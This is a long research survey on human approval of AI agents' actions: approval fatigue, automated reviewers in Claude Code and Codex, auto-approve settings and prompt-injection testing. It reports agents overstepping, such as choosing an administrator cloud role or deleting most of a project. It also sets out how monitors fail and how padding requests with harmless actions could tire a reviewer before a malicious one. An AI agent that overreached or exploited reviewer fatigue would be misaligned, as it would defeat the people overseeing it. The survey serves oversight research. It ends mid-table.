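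Another way to choose when an agent should ask is to record when users interrupt it and have it ask at similar moments in future. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, built CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web sessions, for this purpose. Twenty people each did ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own choice. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over.

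People stepped in for three main reasons. They corrected mistakes or rescued an agent that was repeating itself. They helped with things it handled badly, such as menus and CAPTCHAs. They also stepped in when its choices didn't match their preferences, often because they hadn't stated them. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for instance, might think of specifying a brand only after seeing the agent choose one, so approving a plan at the start can't settle preferences like this.

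Some people also stopped the agent before it could do something irreversible, particularly in tasks where it had gone wrong before. Approval prompts are meant to allow this kind of intervention, but the study does not report how common it was.

How often people stepped in is uncertain. The paper reports 2,748 actions by the agent and 1,476 by people, which would mean people took 35% of the actions. But its averages per session imply only about 500 actions by people, or 16% of the total.

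Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often and when they intervened, how much they did, and whether they gave control back. "Hands-off" users let the agent finish without stepping in. "Takeover" users seldom intervened, but when they did, they tended to step in late and complete the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, early corrections and handed control back.

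These groups suggest that one schedule will not suit everyone, but the study had only 20 participants, an average of five in each of the four groups. The participants were all aged 20 to 30. They could try a task up to three times before choosing which attempt to submit, so the sessions may leave out some of the agent's worst runs.

### Predicting when someone will step in

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. They excluded the hands-off group, who never intervened. The test contained 251 steps, and users had intervened at 37 of them. The table compares the best trained model with some alternatives, using counts calculated from the published rates.

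| Rule or model | Times it would ask | Interventions it predicted | Steps it judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 of 37 | 85.3% |
| Ask at every step | 251 | 37 of 37 | 14.7% |
| Gemma 27B before training | about 222 | 34 of 37 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 27B after training | 16 | 8 of 37 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and step-by-step reasoning | 95 | 21 of 37 | 64.1% |

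The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over untrained models, which did far worse than a rule of never asking. The trained Gemma model judged the same number of steps correctly as that rule. It was still more useful, because half of its 16 requests came at steps where the user had intervened, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

Gemini caught 21 interventions without any training on these sessions, but it asked at more than a third of the steps. Which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed intervention does compared with an unnecessary question. Most of the recorded tasks involved looking up information, where a missed intervention would usually do little harm. For a bank transfer, an agent that asked too often might be preferable.

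Even a perfect predictor of when users step in would have a serious limitation as a security measure, because users step in only when they notice a problem. If they overlook an injected action, it is recorded as one they allowed, and the model learns not to ask at such moments. Someone would have to label harmful actions separately for the model to learn from the users' mistakes as well.

Guo and colleagues also built the predictions into a working agent that asked for help only when it predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people tried it, including four from the original study. On average, they rated it 36.8% higher than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier agent. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, people gave the new agent 5.25 out of 7 and the earlier one 4.05.

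Mostly different people rated the two agents, and they were not randomly assigned, so the new agent may not account for all of the improvement in ratings. The questionnaire covered effort, control, preferences and speed, but the study did not count uncaught mistakes. The new agent used versions of a smaller trained model that had predicted only 8 of the 37 interventions. People may have liked it because it interrupted them less, even when they would have wanted to step in.

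## Dangerous commands in coding sessions and approval fatigue

A coding agent that asks before every command can show a developer dozens of approval prompts in a day, nearly all for harmless commands. In the checkpoint model by Zhou and colleagues, a person's last check is as careful as the first. That is wrong if people suffer from approval fatigue, which means they pay less attention as they answer more prompts. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is the main evidence on how often people approve a dangerous command during routine coding, and on whether they do so more often as a session goes on.

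### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Each of the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment saw one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. They blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), so their unsafe approval rate was 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic published these totals and the two counts of commands on which the person and the software disagreed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

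| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that having a person check whatever the reviewer allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of those (5.2%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (14.6%). The commands the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too. People might do better if the reviewer left them only a few prompts to answer, although Yan's participants did not improve when a reviewer removed 8 of their 18 prompts.

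### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic did not publish how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in this experiment. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), reports a rate of 0.4% for 10,000 tool calls by its employees, but that rate comes from a different set of actions and an earlier version of the reviewer.

The testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. If they denied 13% of harmless ones, that would mean they could hardly tell the two apart. Each tester also answered harmless prompts, so Anthropic may already have the data to calculate the denial rate for harmless commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated reviewers wrongly blocked harmless tasks by pairing each dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command.

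Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement does not list the dangerous commands, and the company appears not to have released a fuller report, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was or how closely the commands matched the kinds of action Anthropic built the reviewer to block.

The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and some may have thought they were supposed to keep the agent working. Their result is clear, but the size of the gap between people and software in ordinary work is therefore uncertain.

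Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% average could hide large differences between people. One tester in seven might read every command and catch nearly all the dangerous ones, or everyone might catch one occasionally. In the first case, the careful minority might be safer approving commands themselves than using auto mode. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action manually.

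It isn't clear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in a post about the announcement. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

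### The fall during a session

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic gives no counts for the early and late groups, but even if the late group had only 100 testers, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance.

It is less certain that answering prompts caused the fall. Anthropic does not say how it set the length of each session or chose when the dangerous command would appear. If sessions ran until testers finished their work or ran out of time, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who answered quickly without reading them.

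A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a third of testers read carefully and block 40% of dangerous commands, the rest skim and block 5%, and nobody gets tired. The whole group would block about 17% early in the session. If only the skimmers reached 50 prompts, the late rate would be 5%, the same as the published rate. That is an extreme case, since some careful testers probably reached 50 prompts too. Longer sessions may also have involved harder tasks that left people less attention for the prompts.

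A better test would give all testers the same number of prompts and choose at random whether the dangerous command came 5th or 60th. The two groups would then differ mainly in how many prompts they had answered before seeing the command.

Even if fatigue caused the whole fall in the blocking rate, it would account for few of the approvals. If testers had blocked 17% of dangerous commands throughout, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143, preventing about 36 of the 910 approvals. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore apparently not have prevented most of them. However, some testers may have brought a habit of clicking Allow from their own work, and the experiment could not detect that kind of fatigue.

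### Players who expected threats

A browser game provides weak evidence on whether Anthropic's testers were inattentive or didn't recognise the danger. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026), the game's developer analysed 409,000 decisions from about 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats.

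| Kind of threat | Example | Unsafe approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Plant a scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | Install a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Read a file of cloud credentials | 35.0% |

These forewarned players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The people and the commands differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that expecting a threat makes a big difference, and that many of the testers could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

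Players did much worse when the command itself looked ordinary. They approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time, more than any other threat. This command runs whatever script the project has saved under the name "analyze", and here the script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Players approved the three threats of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other commands that sent data out or ran untrusted code. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study likewise approved many forbidden actions when the evidence was in an event log.

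Players' wariness also led them to block many harmless commands. They rejected 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output and 43% of requests to free a network port. The developer picked these as striking examples, so they don't show how often players blocked harmless commands overall. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands.

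The developer says players missed one threat in three and gives a mean accuracy of 66.3%. If that figure covers all decisions, as accuracy normally does, a player would score about the same by approving every command, since roughly 66% were harmless. The rates for each kind of threat are more informative.

These figures come from people who chose to play a game about spotting threats, many of whom probably heard about it on the technology forum Hacker News. Players could repeat the game and learn the commands. A few commands had no clearly right answer. For instance, players approved reading a shell settings file 45.9% of the time. Reading this file is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords in it.

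scalex.dev also reports a possible sign of fatigue. Players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats towards the end of a play. But an average play had only about ten commands, and the clock was running out by then, so hurrying is at least as likely an explanation.

### Checking code without exposing the defect

People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss its defects. This often happened to the 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. In two of each person's six programming tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

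They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39.4%). The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
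| Produced evidence of the defect and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed the defect some other way | 2 |

In one task, the agent's function for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Reading the code could also expose the mistake, but asking the agent to "check" its work might not.

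People who missed a defect were usually confident in the result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect. Taking longer may not have helped them catch defects, since fixing a defect also takes time.

Programming skill seems to have helped participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them and advanced programmers 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

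Participants improved during the session, the opposite of what fatigue would cause. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the halves, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant said that learning about a failure made them check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped.

Seeing checks fail may make people more careful only briefly. Each half of the session also included a task in which the checks visibly failed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the overall fix rate was about the same whether the visible failure came before the silent defect (40%) or after it (39%). A larger study would have to confirm that one task with correct code is enough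 to make people relax.

These participants judged finished code, so their results are not approval rates, and six tasks are too few to test for fatigue. But most of them checked more than the study required, so telling people to check an agent's work more carefully may help little unless they also know what to test.

### Reviews of agents' code over seven months

Fatigue might also build up over weeks or months of working with agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in public records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Coding agents propose changes there through pull requests, which a person can approve, comment on or send back for revision. The researchers followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents, 11,429 reviews in all.

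The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. It rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the code, averaging 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the latest tenth.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. They found that approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. However, the researchers did not measure the quality of the agents' code, and the companies behind the agents updated them during the study. If the code improved, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it.

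The researchers argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as closely, so the fall in comments suggests habituation. This argument is weak because reviewers often comment to point out problems, and better code would have fewer of them. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that includes time when nobody was looking at the code, so it doesn't show whether people read more or less carefully.

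People who get tired of prompts can also turn them off, which leaves no approvals to count. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of agents damaging files involved auto-approved actions. The researchers explain that some users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### When asking more often lets more harm through

If people do tire, an agent that asks about everything could be less safe than one that asks selectively. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan explores this with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer stops every dangerous action up to a certain number of prompts, the capacity *C*. After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action at prompt number *n* is

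*r*(*n*) = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*),

with a minimum of 0.2. In other words, each prompt beyond the capacity lowers the chance by 2 percentage points until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, half of those at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a day and 10 are dangerous. Software ranks them by risk, sends the riskiest to this reviewer and lets the rest run. The riskiest 25 include 7 of the dangerous actions, the next 25 include 2, and the remaining 50 include 1. The table shows the average result if the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the prompts.

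| Actions referred to the person | Dangerous actions that run without a prompt | Dangerous actions the person approves | Total let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Going from 25 prompts to 50 is worthwhile, because the person sees two more dangerous actions and is only starting to tire. The next 50 prompts show the person only one more dangerous action, and answering them is so tiring that the person approves several others.

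Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A language model scored the risk of the less clear cases. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy referred 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while referring every action let through 57%. Both figures are high partly because the model was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in this set.

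An attacker could exploit the same weakness by having the agent propose many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, a cautious policy that refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer produces 44 prompts from 50 harmless actions. The malicious action is the 45th prompt, and a reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 40% chance of approving it. A policy that refers only 26% of routine actions would produce 13 prompts before the malicious one, so the reviewer would still be fully alert.

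This is a simulation with no human participants. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that too many prompts reduce safety follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. In the formula, attention also never recovers after a break, and a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

The last assumption makes a big difference. Suppose the person in the example instead blocks 17% of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly in line with Anthropic's testers. On average, 8.8 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through with 25 prompts, 8.5 with 50 and 8.9 with 100. The number of prompts would hardly matter, because the person would catch so few dangerous actions in every case. Reducing prompts helps much more if people read the ones that remain.

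### Planting test errors to measure attention

An organisation that relies on human approval could measure reviewers' attention directly, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes, by planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. Anthropic's experiment used a similar method. An employer could respond to missed canaries by giving the reviewer a break, other work or more training.

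Measuring one person this way would take a lot of canaries. If someone catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. With one canary in every 100 prompts, even that rough estimate would take 2,000 prompts. More frequent canaries would produce an estimate sooner, but people would come to expect them and might read more carefully than usual. An employer would also need to count refusals of harmless actions.

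Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. People might then focus on spotting canaries instead of real errors. This position paper includes no new data from people, so it doesn't show whether canaries improve attention.

*Stop Pressing 1*, a poster by Sabri at the 2026 security conference DEF CON 34, describes software for running such tests. A person has to type a prediction of what the agent is about to do before approving the action, and the software then compares the prediction with what the agent does. The planted errors include hidden changes to a tool call's arguments and misleading summaries. Sabri plans to count how often people catch these errors and how often they flag harmless requests.

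The poster's abstract reports no results from people. A companion abstract by Sabri describes a pilot in high school computer science classes but does not give the number of students or any findings. So it is still unknown whether typing a prediction helps people catch more errors, or whether they would soon type predictions as automatically as they click Allow.

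## What users of deployed coding agents approve, and the spread of auto-approve modes

Researchers can plant a dangerous command in an experiment and count how many participants approve it, but the participants are seldom working on their own projects. Companies that sell coding agents can record what people approve in ordinary use. Anthropic has published several figures on what Claude Code users approve, and cites them to argue that an automated reviewer should answer most approval prompts for the user.

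### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. The two figures are not good evidence of a trend, because Anthropic did not specify in either post which weeks, which users or how many prompts the figure covers, or whether it pools all prompts (so that heavy users count for more) or averages across users. If both measured the same thing, the rejection rate fell by more than half in five months, from 7% to 3%. Such a fall could have happened because newer models proposed fewer commands that users wanted to reject, rather than because users reviewed commands less carefully.

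Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would also approve nearly all of them. For example, if 1 prompt in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. The table shows two hypothetical users who each answer 1,000 prompts, 5 of them dangerous, and reject 30 in total.

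| | Dangerous commands approved | Harmless commands approved | All commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger | 0 of 5 | 970 of 995 (97.5%) | 97% |
| Catches none | 5 of 5 | 965 of 995 (97.0%) | 97% |

Approval rates alone don't distinguish these two people. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Response times would also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second, but neither post includes them.

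Anthropic contrasts the 3% rejection rate for individual prompts with the 39% rejection rate for plans. The higher rate shows that users don't accept everything Claude Code proposes, but the two kinds of rejection mean different things. According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation for these settings, a user who rejects a plan chooses "No, keep planning" and tells the agent what to change. If Anthropic counts each version of a plan separately, someone who revises a plan twice and then approves it has rejected two plans out of three. A 39% rejection rate would then mean about 64 revisions for every 100 approved plans. That looks like ordinary collaboration, whereas a single command usually leaves much less to discuss.

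### How users avoid prompts

Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and Anthropic said the share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule offers little more protection than the first, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or run other commands. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let almost anything run; if they cover only those with rules, about 24% of active users did.

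Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These choices are very different, because someone who clicks "don't ask again" for one command may still read every other prompt. The figure also seems to include people who did either thing only once.

The share of sessions that begin with permission checks off, 25%, is a better guide to current practice. But it counts interactive sessions, not people, so a developer who opens 20 short sessions a day counts 20 times as much as one who opens a single session. It also includes any sessions in isolated environments, where an agent can do less damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced auto mode, advised developers to skip permission checks only in such environments. The figures don't show how many followed that advice.

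People who build these systems take the same shortcuts. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inside the company let every command beginning with "python" run outside the agent's restrictions. One user's settings always allowed the agent to start another copy of Codex with its safeguards off. Convenience is a more likely explanation than ignorance of the risks, since these users work at an AI company.

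Allow-rules also make approval rates harder to compare. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 prompts, then saves a rule covering 500 of the commands she always approves. She now sees 500 prompts and approves 470, so her approval rate drops from 97% to 94% although her judgement hasn't changed. A rate from Claude Code therefore isn't directly comparable with one from a product that requires approval for different actions, or even with an earlier rate from Claude Code.

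### What reports of damaged files can show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, which give some idea of what can happen when nobody checks an agent's actions. Of these, 205 came from GitHub's issue pages and others from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The reports cover 13 agents, including Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent (37).

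Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that someone had suffered, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work.

They linked 105 reports to problems with user review. Of these, 80 involved auto-approved actions and 31 involved uninformative prompts, with six reports in both groups. One person had turned off Cursor's deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

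Among cases where the report made clear whether the user could recover the files, 40% involved some permanent loss. This may overstate the share among all mishaps, because people are more likely to report dramatic losses.

The reports also don't show how often auto-approved sessions go wrong, since they leave out the sessions that caused no trouble. Comparing the 80 reports (27.6% of the total) with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with checks off doesn't show that prompts make hardly any difference, because the two figures cover different products and periods. Many people may also never report damage they blame on their own settings, and developers may turn off checks mainly when they have backups or are working in an isolated environment.

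The researchers propose relying less on command approval. Their file system, YoloFS, holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them at the end. During the work, it prompts the user only before sensitive access, such as reading a private key. The user sees which files changed without having to work that out from a command, but could still overlook one bad change in a long list.

### How auto mode decides

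Anthropic's answer to approval fatigue is auto mode, whose automated reviewer, unlike the one in Yan's experiment, can block actions. Anthropic describes the process roughly as follows, with some exceptions:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and a narrow allow-rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow-rules, such as the one for Python, because they would let dangerous commands skip the reviewer.
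2. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without a review.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands and network requests, go to the automated reviewer, which allows or blocks them.
4. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer way. The user gets a notification and can let the agent retry the action.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code starts showing approval prompts again. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

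For example, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account, and auto mode blocked the action. A person who saw only the name of the role might have approved it, since the request itself was legitimate.

The last step still relies on the user's judgement. By then, the agent has repeatedly tried to do things the reviewer considered unsafe. A user who clicks Allow out of habit would let the next action run and return the agent to auto mode.

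The reviewer sees the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. In its March post, Anthropic explained that this keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and keeps a prompt injection in a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. But the reviewer may be unable to tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or made up a job number.

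Anthropic built this early version with two stages. The first decided quickly and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second reasoned about the action more carefully. The table shows how this affected two kinds of mistake in Anthropic's tests.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

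The second stage prevented most of the unnecessary blocks, but the reviewer then missed more of the actions it should have stopped. The test included only 52 overreach actions, taken from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. The reviewer missed about nine of them. With so few cases, its true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Conleash's designers found a similar weakness when they replayed real sessions. Auto mode caught very few of the actions that went beyond an earlier approval.

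### From a preview to the default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the usual starting mode in less than eight months.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Preview for customers on the Team plan |
| 18–22 May | Available on the individual Pro plan |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Planned default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans |
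| By 12 November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

The May date comes from Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), a list of product changes. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise plan customers, developers who pay through its API and customers of cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, so that administrators could review the change. It added the plan for other Claude apps to the same post on 22 October. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records the last change in the table, after a check of the software on 12 November.

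A few kinds of session still start in Manual mode, where Claude Code needs approval for most edits, shell commands and network requests. These include sessions set up for health data under the US privacy law HIPAA, and runs started by a script, where there may be nobody to answer a prompt. Users who had chosen a different default can keep it.

Anthropic says that in Manual mode, many prompts for shell commands now include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode for the rest of the session. When a user approves a plan, the first option listed usually starts auto mode too. A single approval can therefore remove most later prompts.

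This will also change how future usage data should be interpreted. Many people who stay in Manual mode after the default changes will have chosen to, and they may be unusually careful or have unusually sensitive work. An approval rate below 97% among them won't show that users in general have started reading prompts.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, is also concerned that the default applies to people who have never thought about the choice. He had switched to auto mode himself before August and accepted responsibility for the result. He recommends that developers still configure the mode for themselves. Claude Code does show a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode by default, and in a terminal this notice appears only once.

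Anthropic has kept approval prompts for some actions in other products. In October 2026, it introduced Claude Duet, an agent that handles scheduling, messages and purchases for professionals and small businesses. According to Inc. Russia, Duet uses the same automated reviewer as Claude Code, but also waits for the user's consent before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It can't trade securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves. Many of those actions affect other people or are hard to undo, so a mistaken approval by the software would be serious. But users could develop approval fatigue with these prompts too.

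### Codex and other coding agents

Codex reduces approval prompts mainly by running commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections they can use. By default, the agent can edit most files in the project and read many others on the computer, but has no network access, as OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains. It needs approval only to go beyond those limits.

In April 2026, OpenAI added Auto-review, which sends these requests to an automated reviewer instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. For the seven it did not approve, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Without Auto-review, users would have had to answer 720 prompts instead of three.

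The automated reviewer's approval rate here was 99.0%, even higher than the 97% that Anthropic considers a sign of careless clicking. Trębacz and colleagues present this rate as a sign that the reviewer rarely interferes with the agent's work. Their evidence that it also catches dangerous actions comes from artificial test cases, in which it stopped 90.3% of overreach actions and 99.3% of injected actions that would run outside code or send data out. The second rate fell to 90.2% when the test included attacks that deleted or altered data, partly because the reviewer rated some of them too minor to block.

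Auto-review differs from Claude Code's auto mode in two important ways. First, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer receives the results of the agent's tool calls, which gives it more context for judging a request but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. Second, after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the current turn instead of going back to asking the user for each approval. The user can then approve a denied action once, but the reviewer may still reject it.

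OpenAI's documentation from May listed the user, not Auto-review, as the default reviewer. OpenAI's *running codex safely* shows that the company turns on Auto-review in its internal settings and requires employees to keep the sandbox. Users outside OpenAI can choose "full access", which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired a stricter setting that asked before every change, even inside the sandbox. Users who want that review now have to write rules for it.

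Other products have different defaults. The table gives the default file protections that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists for five agents. The second and third columns cover the agents' own file tools. Shell commands can get around those restrictions unless a sandbox or another rule stops them.

| Agent | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
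| Claude Code (Manual mode) | Asks before changes | Asks | Optional |
| Codex | Allows changes | Asks to read, refuses changes | On |
| Cursor | Allows changes | Allows changes | On |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Asks before changes | Refuses access | Optional |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks before changes | Refuses access | Optional |

If a command fails inside the sandbox, both Codex and Cursor can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. The researchers found that repeated requests lead people to turn the sandbox off. A sandbox that blocks too much ordinary work can therefore cause approval fatigue too.

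These defaults also affect approval rates. A Gemini CLI user with the default settings approves ordinary edits one by one, while a Codex user doesn't. If the Gemini user has a higher approval rate, it may only be because she answers more prompts about harmless edits.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then rated any harm from 0 to 10 (deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7) and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

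Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says it found a gap at every severity level it tested. The evidence is useful because it comes from people's actual work, but it has serious limitations.

The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags in each mode. Suppose 63 of 10,000 sessions cause serious harm in each mode, and the system flags all 63. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of them contain serious harm. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, 2.4% do, even though auto mode prevented no harm. The system might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for instance, it flagged sessions where the reviewer had already blocked a dangerous action. Anthropic doesn't explain how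 the system chose sessions or say how many it flagged in each mode.

The users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode, because people in auto mode in May and June had chosen it. Anthropic had advised careful manual review for high-stakes systems. If people followed that advice, they used manual approval when working on live databases, where serious harm is most likely, and the difference between the groups could come partly from the work they were doing.

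Broad allow-rules also make the manual group harder to interpret. If a session counted as manually approved even when a rule had let the harmful command run, the user may never have seen a prompt for it. That would be a problem with how people use manual approval, but it would be little evidence of how well they judge the prompts they see.

Some differences could make auto mode look worse. If people leave it running for longer, the agent has more opportunities to cause harm in each session. Anthropic could account for this by reporting harm per 1,000 actions. A stronger test would randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and examine a sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

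The model's ratings are another source of uncertainty because Anthropic doesn't say how often people agreed with them or whether the model could tell which mode a session had used. A consistent rating error would affect both groups, but not necessarily equally.

### Tests with simulated attacks

Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injections. The firm created 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to an irreversible action such as fraud or the theft of private data.

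| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three Claude models in auto mode | 0% |
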